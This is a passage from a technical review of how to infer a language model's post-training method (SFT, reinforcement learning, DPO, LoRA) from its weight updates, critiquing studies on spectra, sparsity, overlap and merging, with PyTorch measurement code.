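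Their interest in the first direction comes from earlier work by Cai and colleagues (2025), who found that it carries nearly all of the reasoning improvement. To test this, researchers keep only the rank-1 part of the update, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, and enlarge it until it has the same overall size as the full update. The enlargement factor is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\sigma_1},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. This factor is the square root of the stable rank. If the stable rank is 49, the test model moves seven times as far in the first direction as the trained model did. The result shows that the direction is useful when amplified. It doesn't show that the direction, at its original strength, accounts for most of the improvement, and Ye and colleagues say that without the scaling it would be too small to have an effect.

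One spectrum can fit both descriptions. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 update has a largest singular value of 1, and the other 4,095 look like random noise with a maximum of 0.2. On a plot, the curve drops steeply after the first value and looks compressible, yet the first direction accounts for only 2.4% of the sum of squared singular values. The two studies' results therefore agree on the general shape, but they could still differ on how much of the update the first few dozen directions hold. A table of cumulative shares would settle this.

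### How a small push can stand out

The random-step calculation used for update sparsity helps explain this shape. Suppose each step moves every weight by the learning rate $\eta$, mostly at random, but a fraction $c$ of the movement follows the same rank-1 pattern every time. After $T$ steps on an $n \times n$ matrix, the repeated pattern has a singular value of about $c\,\eta\,T n$, while the largest singular value of the noise is about $2\eta\sqrt{Tn}$. Their ratio is

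$$\frac{c\sqrt{Tn}}{2}.$$

A small pattern repeated at every step can produce a visible leading singular direction in the update. With 1,200 steps, $n = 4{,}096$ and $c = 0.003$, the pattern's singular value is 3.3 times the largest singular value of the noise, although the pattern accounts for only about 1% of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

The learning rate cancels out of the ratio, at least before rounding, so the shape of the spectrum should depend on how consistent the steps are and how long training lasts. If SFT gradients are more consistent, as the optimizer experiments suggested, SFT updates should be more concentrated in a few directions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested this.

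The straight decline of the smaller singular values can't show whether they are noise, because pure noise has a similar curve. Ye and colleagues argue that this decline shows that training produces the smaller values systematically. But in a large square matrix of random numbers whose largest singular value is 1, the values a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way down the sorted list are about 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20. They fall quickly at first and then almost linearly.

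### What the rest of the update does

Ye and colleagues also removed the smaller directions during training. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated update with its rank-1 part. On Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, this gave a much lower training reward than ordinary GRPO but only slightly lower test accuracy. They conclude that the other directions mostly help the model fit its training data.

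Their tests of other abilities are harder to interpret. Reducing a finished model's update to one direction usually lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, instruction following and safety.

| Model | Instruction following (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.66 | 74.64 | 78.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, full update | 78.18 | 74.29 | 77.41 |
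| Qwen2.5-7B-R1, rank-1 update | 74.64 | 71.15 | 73.22 |

Ye and colleagues infer that the smaller directions maintain these abilities. But if the first row is the parent model, as the table suggests, then the model with none of the update scores highest on all three tests. Removing the smaller directions therefore can't explain the loss by itself. The damage must come from the leading direction, which the rescaling amplifies. Testing the rank-1 part at its original strength would show how much of the drop the rescaling causes.

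They also give a theoretical reason to expect low rank. For a layer with input $x$, the gradient from one token is a rank-1 matrix $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal reaching the layer's output. That is true, but a sum over thousands of tokens can have any rank, and Adam's separate scaling of each weight can increase it further. The SFT gradient also has the same form, so the argument is not a reason to associate low rank with reinforcement learning in particular.

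### Recognizing a merged LoRA update

LoRA produces a much more distinctive spectrum. It trains two thin matrices, $A$ with $r$ columns and $B$ with $r$ rows, and the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = \alpha A B,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. This product has at most $r$ nonzero singular values. Developers often merge it into the base model and save the result in bf16, which adds rounding noise. The spectrum then has $r$ large values followed by a sudden drop.

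For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix might have weights with a standard deviation of 0.018 and receive a rank-16 update whose 16 nonzero singular values are all 0.2. Rounding the merged weights to bf16 typically introduces errors of around 0.00003 per weight, and noise of that size has a largest singular value of about 0.004. The sorted singular values of the weight difference therefore fall from 0.2 to 0.004 between the 16th and 17th, a factor of about 50. The drop is less sharp for a smaller update because rounding removes more of its entries.

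The three rank measures differ widely in how well they detect this. The estimates below are for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

| Update | Numerical rank | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 99.9% | 1,024 | 3,300 |
| Noise plus one value five times the noise maximum | 99.7% | 42 | 3,300 |
| Merged rank-16 LoRA with bf16 rounding | 97% | 16 | 1,100 |

Numerical rank is almost useless here, since even the LoRA update appears to have nearly full rank. Effective rank is insensitive to the single large value, and it greatly overstates the rank of the LoRA update because thousands of tiny singular values add up. Computing it from squared singular values would reduce the LoRA figure to about 20. Stable rank works well in these examples, but it would fall towards 1 if one LoRA direction were much stronger than the others. The best way to find the drop is to plot the sorted singular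 values on a logarithmic scale.

The position of the drop doesn't always equal the rank the developer chose. GeoRA starts its adapter from part of the original weights and subtracts that part from the frozen matrix. The final difference is then

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,(BA - B_0A_0),$$

where $B_0$ and $A_0$ are the starting values. In GeoRA's notation $B$ is the left-hand matrix. This difference can have rank $2r$, so an adapter with $r = 16$ could leave 32 large values. PiSSA, which starts from the largest singular directions of the original matrix, has the same property. Two LoRA stages in succession can also leave up to $r_1 + r_2$ large values. DoRA, another variant, rescales the weights as well as adding a low-rank term, and its difference can have full rank. Any full-parameter training before or after the LoRA stage adds a tail that may hide the drop.

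A clear drop in the spectrum is strong evidence that the developer trained with LoRA, and it gives a good estimate of the rank. It is almost no help in identifying the loss, because developers use LoRA for SFT and DPO, and both Zhang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used it with GRPO. Even a very low rank isn't evidence against RL, since Zhu and colleagues cite a result from Thinking Machines Lab that rank-1 LoRA can match full-parameter reinforcement learning.

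Comparing a LoRA update with a full-parameter reference run is also risky, because the two updates can be nearly perpendicular even when the runs share a dataset and an algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters with GRPO and compared them with the leading direction from full-parameter training on the same dataset. The output side of the two updates aligned better than the input side, but the overall cosine between them was near zero.

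### Principal angles and normalized spectral shift

The second kind of spectral measurement concerns $W$ itself. Its singular value decomposition is $W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. Each column of $V$ is an input direction, which $W$ maps to the output direction in the matching column of $U$, scaled by the matching singular value in $\Sigma$. Training can change the singular values, rotate the directions, or both.

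**Principal angles** measure the rotation. Take the first $k$ output directions before training, $U_{0,k}$, and after training, $U_{+,k}$. The cosines of the angles between the two subspaces are the singular values of their product:

$$\cos \theta_i = \sigma_i\big(U_{0,k}^{\top} U_{+,k}\big).$$

The same formula with $V$ gives the angles for the input directions. In the first example of this section, the leading output direction moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is 36.9°. The leading input direction doesn't move.

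**Normalized spectral shift (NSS)** measures the change in stretching:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{after}}) - \sigma(W_{\text{before}}) \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{before}}) \rVert_2}.$$

It is zero for the rotation. Raising the top-left entry from 2 to 2.2 gives $0.2/2.24 \approx 0.09$.

Both measures depend on the size of the update. NSS can't exceed the size of $\Delta W$ divided by the size of the original matrix. With the update sizes from *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, NSS could be as high as about 0.008 for SFT but no more than 0.0005 for on-policy distillation. So the distillation run would appear to preserve the spectrum better even if both updates pointed in the same direction.

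For principal angles, a standard result called Wedin's theorem limits the sine of the largest angle to roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_1(\Delta W)}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where the denominator is the gap after the $k$th singular value of the original matrix. Adding 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries of a matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1 rotates its leading direction by 0.06°. If the diagonal entries are 1.001 and 1, the same change rotates it by 32°. Large angles are therefore easy to produce wherever singular values lie close together, as most of the smaller ones do.

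### Stable spectra after reinforcement learning

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues used these measures to compare SFT and RLVR. They examined a ProRL model, the two UniReason models and both stages of Klear-Reasoner-8B. In every comparison, RLVR left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the leading directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more.

The UniReason pair is the most useful because both models have the same parent and similar mathematics scores. However, SFT changed far more of the stored weights than GRPO did, so its update is probably considerably larger, and size alone could explain its larger rotations and shifts. Zhu and colleagues use the KL bound to argue that reinforcement learning updates should be small and therefore preserve the spectrum, but the same inequalities apply to an equally small SFT update.

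They also found stable spectra in Llama-3-Instruct models trained with DPO and SimPO, and in models trained with reinforcement learning to search the web or use tools. A stable spectrum therefore can't show whether a model was trained with RLVR or preference optimization.

Adapters provide counterexamples in the other direction. The GeoRA study reports the following values for RLVR with four kinds of adapter.

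| Adapter | NSS, Llama-3.1-8B | NSS, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | 0.395 | 0.418 |
| LoRA | 0.214 | 0.235 |
| MiLoRA (starts from the smallest singular directions) | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| GeoRA | 0.092 | 0.096 |

These shifts are very large for reinforcement learning. If the calculation covers the whole spectrum, an NSS of 0.214 means that the LoRA update is at least 21% as large as the original weights. That is surprising enough to check, but if the table is correct, a large NSS doesn't rule out RLVR.

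### Removing the effect of size

In *ISO*, a later study, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by dividing out the size of the update. They calculated how much a random update would change the singular values, to test whether RLVR specifically avoids changing them.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and so as many independent directions in which it can change, but only 4,096 singular values. To a first approximation, a small update changes the singular values only through 4,096 of those directions. A random update has about 1/4,096 of its squared size in them, so the spectrum changes by only about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 1.6\%$ of the update's size. We should therefore expect near-perfect preservation of the spectrum by default.

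To compare a real update with this expectation, the study defines

$$\kappa = \frac{d_{\text{out}}\, d_{\text{in}}}{\min(d_{\text{out}}, d_{\text{in}})} \cdot \frac{\lVert \operatorname{diag}(U_0^{\top} \Delta W V_0) \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2},$$

where $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ are the matrix's dimensions, and $U_0$ and $V_0$ hold the original singular directions. The diagonal entries are the first-order changes in the singular values. A random update has an average $\kappa$ of 1. An update that avoids changing the spectrum has a lower value, and one that mainly changes the spectrum has a much higher one. In the 2×2 examples, the rotation has $\kappa = 0.2$ and the change from 2 to 2.2 has $\kappa = 2$, the maximum for a matrix of that size.

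| Training stage | Average $\kappa$ by matrix type |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to its distilled version (SFT) | 89 to 1,364 |
| That distilled model after over 3,000 steps of RLVR | 1.02 to 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after distilled SFT | 117 to 4,810 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after RLVR | 1.4 to 3.2 |

The last two rows are the best comparison because both models have the same base. The overall average is 873 for SFT, about 460 times the RLVR average of 1.9. Without the size correction, NSS was about 0.000006 for RLVR, while for SFT it was about 0.01 in most matrix types and 0.4 in the attention output projection.

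These results weaken part of the explanation in *The Path Not Taken*. If RLVR steered its updates into directions that preserve the spectrum, $\kappa$ should be well below 1. It is slightly above 1 in every case, so the updates are close to random in this respect. Zhu and colleagues accept this in *ISO*, concluding that the updates have no strong tendency to preserve singular values. SFT updates, however, change the spectrum far more than random updates of the same size would.

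They also replaced the singular values of an RLVR model with those of its parent while keeping the trained directions, and the model retained most of its improvement. The spectral change accounted for only about 3% of the update's size, which makes this result less striking.

### Whether the contrast survives at equal size

Scaling down an SFT update doesn't change $\kappa$, so the gap between 873 and 1.9 can't come from magnitude alone. This makes the gap stronger evidence than the principal angles or NSS. Rounding noise pulls $\kappa$ towards 1 in small updates, and it may make up half the squared size of a typical RLVR update. This noise could hide a true $\kappa$ of 3 or 4, but not one of several hundred.

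A shorter SFT run at a lower learning rate might still produce an update in a different direction. One reason to suspect this is weight decay, which many training recipes use to shrink every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant $\lambda$. Over the whole run, this multiplies the matrix by a number just below 1, which shrinks all its singular values by the same factor and leaves its singular vectors unchanged. Such a change has the highest possible $\kappa$, equal to the larger dimension of the matrix.

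With $\lambda = 0.1$, 10,000 steps of SFT at an average learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ would shrink the weights by about 5%, while 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning at $10^{-6}$ would shrink them by 0.01%. In the random-step calculation, the shrinkage grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the rest of the update grows only with its square root. A long run with strong weight decay would therefore have a high $\kappa$ whatever its loss.

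There are signs that something like this affected the SFT models. Zhu and colleagues describe a general contraction of the spectrum in the 1.5B distilled model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the attention output projection is 5,120 × 5,120, so its $\kappa$ can be at most 5,120. The SFT model averages 4,810, which is 94% of that maximum. Almost all of the change in those matrices consists of altered singular values. Ordinary weight decay wouldn't shrink one type of matrix by 40% and the others by 1%, so there may also be a separate rescaling or a mismatch with the base. Both would need to be ruled out before attributing the figure to SFT.

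### A study that found no difference

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, came to a different conclusion about SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 11B Llama model with SFT, then with PPO from the SFT checkpoint, on a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. In the attention matrices they examined, neither stage changed the singular values by more than about 0.005. They also report that the rotation curves for the two stages "lie on top of each other".

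This agrees with Zhu and colleagues about reinforcement learning but not about SFT. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Jin and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. That rate is common in reinforcement learning but 30 to 80 times lower than the SFT rates in the OLMo recipes. Their SFT checkpoints came from step 800 for Qwen and step 1,100 for Llama. If the low learning rate does explain the disagreement, the large rotations and spectral shifts in other SFT models come mainly from larger updates.

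The evidence on rotation is weaker than the evidence on singular values. Jin and colleagues say they kept all the singular vectors when computing principal angles. For a square matrix, the singular vectors from before and after training then span the same space, so every angle is zero. For other matrices, the formula sorts the angles from smallest to largest, so a curve that rises from 25° to 90° doesn't show that the leading directions moved least. For even the smallest angle to be 25°, the update's largest singular value would have to be at least 42% of the trained matrix's largest singular value, which is hard to believe at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The paper is also an unfinished draft that still contains the researchers' notes.

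Another of their experiments shows that two training stages can rotate a matrix by the same amount in different directions, so similar angles don't imply similar updates. When they replaced the reinforcement learning model's singular directions with the SFT model's, Llama's accuracy on a modified version of the game fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's fell from 19.8% to 19.0%.

A decisive comparison would use SFT and GRPO models trained from the same parent with the same optimizer and weight decay, with checkpoints saved often enough to find pairs with equal $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F$. If $\kappa$ were still hundreds of times higher for SFT, the difference would come from the loss or the data. For now, it is reasonable to treat a high $\kappa$ as moderate evidence of a long, intensive SFT stage. A $\kappa$ near 1 is weaker evidence of RLVR, because any update without a consistent effect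 on the spectrum would also give a $\kappa$ near 1.

### Doing the measurement

The code below computes the main measures for one matrix.

```python
a = parent[name].double()
b = child[name].double()
d = b - a

s = torch.linalg.svdvals(d)
p = s / s.sum()
stable_rank = (s**2).sum() / s[0]**2
effective_rank = torch.exp(-(p * torch.log(p + 1e-30)).sum())

U, s0, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(a, full_matrices=False)
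nss = (torch.linalg.svdvals(b) - s0).norm() / s0.norm()
shift = ((U.T @ d) * Vh).sum(dim=1)
kappa = max(d.shape) * shift.norm()**2 / d.norm()**2

c = (d * a).sum() / (a * a).sum()
```

1. **Use 64-bit arithmetic.** An NSS of 0.000006 is small enough for errors in a 32-bit decomposition to distort it.
2. **Skip matrices with no changes.** Several of these measures divide by the size of the update.
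3. **Check for uniform shrinkage.** The last line finds the multiple of the original matrix that best fits the update. A value of −0.05 means that the matrix shrank by about 5%. Subtract `c * a` from `d` and recompute $\kappa$ to see how much of it came from rescaling.
4. **Shuffle the update.** Randomly rearranging the entries of `d` keeps their sizes and sparsity but destroys any pattern. Singular values well above the largest one from the shuffled matrix reflect real structure, which can be as simple as a few rows that changed more than the rest.

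## Finding which layers and which weights changed

The number of changed weights and the spectrum of the update don't show where in the model the changes are. In public models, the location depends mostly on the parent checkpoint, so it is weaker evidence of the method than it would be if different methods changed different layers, or different weights within a layer. Much of the pattern probably comes from which of the parent's weights were already small.

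### Layers and matrix types

Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity layer by layer in a DPO model and a PRIME model. The normalization weights barely changed, but the updates to all the other matrix types were about equally sparse at every depth.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu et al.) reports a similar pattern in the 7B models it examined. Reinforcement learning changed transformer layers at all depths to a similar degree, but changed few weights in the embedding and output matrices. SFT also barely changed the embeddings, but it changed the output matrix substantially.

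A heavily changed output matrix could be a sign of SFT. Wu and colleagues attribute the change to training on labelled examples. But the reinforcement learning loss passes through the same matrix, so a higher learning rate in SFT could also explain the difference between the two methods. Comparing them at the same learning rate would show which explanation is right.

The embeddings change less because, in a model with separate embedding and output matrices, an embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the training text. If a mathematics dataset uses 20,000 of a model's 100,000 tokens, the other 80,000 rows get no gradient. Every row of the output matrix gets a gradient, because each prediction involves a score for every token. The changed embedding rows should therefore reveal some of the tokens in the training data, such as those for code or a particular language. This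 is one of the few ways the location of changes could directly help identify a dataset.

### Normalization weights

Rounding to bf16 is enough to explain why the normalization weights did not change, even if reinforcement learning updates them like any other weights. A weight that starts at 1 has to fall by about 0.002 or rise by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that takes roughly 2,000 consecutive steps down or 3,900 consecutive steps up. If the steps go up and down at random, a typical weight would take almost 4 million steps to move by even 0.002.

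At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a more common rate for SFT, 100–200 steps in the same direction are enough to change a normalization weight near 1, but random steps would still take about 9,500. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues finding almost no change in the normalization weights after SFT either. Unchanged normalization weights are therefore not a sign of reinforcement learning. Widespread changes in those near 1 are more informative, because they suggest a high learning rate or a very long run.

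### SFT and GRPO on the same problems

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compares two separate training runs of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, one with SFT and one with GRPO. Both runs used a set of 91,000 school-level mathematics questions, with the same batch sizes and total number of questions. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1, while GRPO used the model's own. The paper measures how much each attention and MLP matrix changed.

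Query and key matrices changed most under both GRPO and SFT, particularly in the middle layers. SFT also changed middle-layer MLPs more than early-layer ones. On the paper's normalized scale, the changes ranged from about 0.00105 to 0.0014 for GRPO and from 0.04 to 0.07 for SFT.

The SFT changes were roughly 40–50 times as large, but the SFT learning rate was also 50 times as high ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ compared with $10^{-6}$), so learning rate could account for the whole difference in size. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They tried raising the GRPO learning rate, but training was unstable and the model ended up worse than before.

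Their result doesn't really conflict with the even distribution that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because under GRPO the most changed matrices changed only about a third more than the least changed ones. Even that difference may reflect the size of the parent model's weights. If the scale divides each matrix's change by the magnitude of its original weights, a matrix with small weights will score higher when all weights move equally far. Adam tends to move weights by similar distances, so the query and key matrices could rank first just because their weights are smaller.

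Rajani and colleagues suggest that reasoning training mainly teaches a model to attend to different tokens. They tested this for SFT by training only the query and key matrices, which had changed most. The model scored 34% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 35% before training and 42% after full SFT. Training these matrices alone was therefore not enough for the model to learn the task.

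In another SFT run, Rajani and colleagues froze MLPs in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. Accuracy stayed at 42% on MATH-500, rose from 25% to 36% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and fell from 18% to 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test. They call the results inconclusive. They didn't try freezing with GRPO and had only one parent model, which had already been through RLVR.

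### Stripes in rows and columns

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models listed as descendants of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each position in a matrix, they counted how many of the five models had a changed weight. When mapped, the counts form stripes, which run along rows in the query, key and value projections and along columns in the output projection. In the first three, some rows changed in most of the models and others in few.

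In Zhu and colleagues' own run from the same parent, the stripes were already there after 240 optimizer steps. By 1,200 steps many more weights had changed, but the rows with the most changes were largely the same. They also found stripes in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the pretrained model biases updates towards particular regions.

Differences in weight size between rows could also produce stripes, without any steering. Suppose that every weight moves the same typical distance, as in the earlier calculation for 1,200 steps at $10^{-6}$. About 39% of the stored values would change in a row with weights of ordinary size, about 60% in a row with weights half as large, and about 21% in a row with weights twice as large. The resulting stripes would appear in the same places in every run and from early in training. Plotting the share of changed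 weights in each row against the average size of its weights would test this explanation.

### How much two runs overlap

Zhu and colleagues measured how similar the five models' changes were with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

For the query projection in block 13, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If two runs change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights independently, the chance level is

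$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

Two runs that each change about 60% of the weights would have an overlap of 0.43 by chance. Out of 100 weights, both runs would change $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 100 = 36$ and at least one would change 84, and $36/84 \approx 0.43$. The measured 0.58 corresponds to both runs changing about 44 weights out of the 76 that at least one changed. So if one run changed a weight, the chance that another run also changed it was about 73% instead of 60%. The other six matrix types had overlaps of 0.55–0.60, with chance levels of 0.37–0.47.

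Chance is a poor baseline, though, because both runs start from the same weights, and the small ones change most easily in bf16. Two runs with unrelated updates will therefore change more of the same weights than chance predicts. If the weights are normally distributed and each run changes 60% of them, rounding alone gives a Jaccard overlap of about 0.55, which accounts for most of the gap between 0.43 and 0.58.

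Mukherjee and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically. They trained pairs of DPO models from the same SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, changing either the random seed or the dataset. To vary the seed, data and algorithm together, they also trained a DPO model from the parent of the public PRIME model and compared it with the PRIME model. The overlap in the table is the share of the sparser run's changed weights that the other run also changed.

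| What differed | Measured overlap | By chance | Estimate from weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 59% |
| Training data | 67.1% | 36.7% | 72% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 58% |

The last column assumes that weights move randomly, that the two runs are independent, and that every weight within a run moves the same typical distance. That distance is the one that produces the run's measured share of changed weights, given the earlier bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.018, bf16 rounding and the $10^{-5}$ tolerance.

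These estimates are close to the measured overlaps, even though the simulated runs share only their starting weights. The match may be partly luck, since a real model's weights don't all follow one bell curve. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork, but the overlap could consist mostly of weights that were small to begin with.

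On either interpretation, the location of the changed weights is weak evidence of which algorithm was used. DPO and PRIME use different losses and different sources of responses, yet their updates overlap at about 2.6 times the chance level, compared with about 1.6 times for two DPO runs that differ only in their seed. The ratio is probably higher for DPO and PRIME because those updates are sparser and therefore more concentrated in the smallest weights. An investigator who found a 60% overlap between an unknown update and a GRPO run could conclude that the two models probably have the same parent, but not that the unknown method was GRPO.

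### Principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also compared the changed weights with the principal weights, the entries with the largest absolute values in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix. They built the approximation by keeping only the $k$ largest singular values in the matrix's singular value decomposition, then selected a fixed share of its entries, starting from the largest.

Principal weights aren't always large in the original matrix. For example, the matrix on the left has singular values 3 and 1, and the one on the right is its rank-1 approximation:

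$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.28 & 0.96 \\ 0.96 & 1.72 \end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.92 & 1.44 \\ 1.44 & 1.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry of 1.72 is the second largest in the original but the smallest in the approximation. If three of the four entries count as principal, they include the two entries of 0.96 but not the 1.72.

Earlier research had found that disturbing principal weights badly damages a model's reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues use them as a proxy for the directions to which the model's outputs are most sensitive. Their theory predicts that reinforcement learning avoids these directions. In the RLVR models, the changed weights did include fewer principal weights and more small weights than expected by chance. Most of the principal weights that changed were also small. Models trained with DPO, SimPO, or reinforcement learning for tool use showed the same avoidance,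 so this pattern can't be used to distinguish RLVR from preference optimization.

Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights rarely change in bf16 because of rounding, so principal weights would change less often than others even if training had no bias against changing them. A fairer test would compare principal and other weights of the same size. If the principal weights still changed less often, that would be evidence for the theory.

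Zhu and colleagues say that SFT, by contrast, targets principal weights. Counting changed weights can hardly test this claim when the update is dense. In Klear-Reasoner's SFT stage, 99.4% of weights changed. If half of all the weights are principal, they must make up between 49.7% and 50.3% of those that changed, whichever weights SFT targets. Testing the claim requires measuring the size of each change as well as its position.

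They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning while freezing different sets of weights. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights left trainable | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
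| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score both times, as the theory predicts. Rounding would also produce this result, because small updates to large weights are often lost when the weights are rounded to bf16 for computation. The differences are also modest, since training a random selection of weights came within about two points of full training.

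### Rotating a layer without changing its function

The most direct test of whether the parent determines the location is to rewrite some of its weights without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues did this to two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. In an attention head, the value projection produces a vector $v$, and the output projection $W_O$ then acts on the part of the result that comes from $v$. If $R$ is a rotation, one can replace $v$ with $Rv$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^\top$. The result is the same, because

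$$W_O R^{\top} R v = W_O v.$$

In one experiment, researchers rotated the heads in layer 25 and both rotated and reordered the heads in layer 20. They then ran reinforcement learning on the altered model and compared the changed positions with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to about chance in the two altered layers but remained high in all the others.

This is good evidence that where the changes occur depends on the parent's particular weights, since the altered model initially gave the same outputs. Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates, but rotation also changes which weights are small. Suppose two matching weights in a head are 0.03 and 0.001. Rotating them by 45° gives about 0.021 and 0.022. The smaller weight originally needed to move by only about 0.000004 to change in bf16, but after the rotation both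 need to move by about 0.00006. Rounding alone would therefore move the visible changes to different positions.

The result for layer 20 is harder to interpret because, unless one reverses the shuffle before comparing, each position in the altered layer belongs to a different head than in the original. The overlap could therefore fall even if training had changed the same weights. Rotating the heads back and then comparing the updates in higher precision would help separate the effects of geometry from those of rounding.

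### Retraining only the changed weights

In the experiment described earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the changed weights, and the result matched the full run on 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of that agreement comes from the frozen weights. If the full run left 80% of the weights unchanged, freezing them guarantees agreement on those 80%. The two DPO models would then agree on about 70% of the weights that training could change (14 of the remaining 20 percentage points), and the two PRIME models on a little over half.

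The retrained models performed well. The DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for full training, and its training loss was consistently lower. The PRIME model solved 72.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.8% for full training. This difference of only 12 problems may be noise.

The experiment did not include a run that trained only a random set of weights of the same size. Zhu and colleagues' random mask is a partial substitute. Training with it did almost as well as full training, but it covered 74% of the weights rather than a fifth. The weights in the experiment were also chosen from a completed run on the same data. A stronger test of whether a subnetwork is reusable would take the set found with one algorithm, retrain only those weights with another, and compare the result with retraining a random set of weights of equally small magnitude.

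### Merging models from the same parent

Wu and colleagues studied the direction of the changes as well as their location. They merged pairs of models from the same parent, for instance by averaging their weights, to see whether the merged model kept both models' abilities. Reinforcement learning changed 14.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights to produce Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and 23.3% to produce Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero. If the two sets of changes were independent, 3.3% of the weights would have changed in both models. The actual figure was 11.5%, or about four-fifths of the weights that changed in the first model. The calculation from weight size predicts about 8%, so it does not fully explain the overlap.

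Training changed many of the same weights in both models, but 49% of these moved in opposite directions, almost exactly the 50% expected if the directions were unrelated. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the cosine between the two updates was close to zero in nearly every layer. Shared location and shared direction are therefore separate evidence, and direction has more potential to identify training data or an earlier training stage that the models shared.

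DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, which came from the same team, may also share a training stage. 18.5% of their listed parent's weights changed in both models, and only about a tenth of those moved in opposite directions. If all changes were the same size, the cosine between the two updates would be about 0.56, which is very high for independent runs on mathematics and code. One model may have started from the other, or both from an intermediate checkpoint. Subtracting DeepScaleR's weights from DeepCoder's would help settle this. Both models are among the five that Zhu and colleagues compared, so a shared history would have raised the overlap they measured.

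Wu and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two 7B reinforcement learning models produced a model that scored 63.0% on the MATH benchmark, below both the original models' average of 76.3% and their parent's 71.5%. Merging two 7B SFT models, however, gave scores above the pair's average. They conclude that reinforcement learning finds separate, fragile shortcuts that interfere with one another when combined.

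This contrast is less consistent for the smaller models. All four methods for merging the 1.5B SFT models also reduced MATH scores, by 4–14 points. The paper reports identical averaging results on both benchmarks (55.64% and 47.34%) for two different pairs of 1.5B reinforcement learning models, so one entry may be a copying error. It is also odd that averaging two small updates would make a 7B model worse than its parent, so the evaluation's answer extraction is worth checking.

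Two other papers give more reason to expect updates from reinforcement learning to combine well. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that on-policy training gives updates for different tasks little overlap, so they interfere less than SFT updates. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that updates shrink as the model's answers improve and the advantages get smaller. Adam's rescaling would cancel part of that effect. Near-perpendicular updates could merge well or badly, because they don't directly oppose each other but can still disrupt the same computation. Whether two models merge well is therefore not a reliable test of how developers trained them.

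### Measuring overlap fairly

The code below compares two updates from the same parent, one matrix at a time. It groups the weights by bf16 exponent, so that the spacing between adjacent bf16 values is the same within each group, and calculates how many weights to expect both runs to change if the runs are independent within each group.

```python
a = parent[name].to(torch.bfloat16)
m1 = run1[name].to(torch.bfloat16) != a
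m2 = run2[name].to(torch.bfloat16) != a
size = torch.frexp(a.float()).exponent

expected = 0.0
for e in size.unique():
    g = size == e
    p1 = m1[g].float().mean().item()
    p2 = m2[g].float().mean().item()
    expected += g.sum().item() * p1 * p2

print("shared:", (m1 & m2).sum().item())
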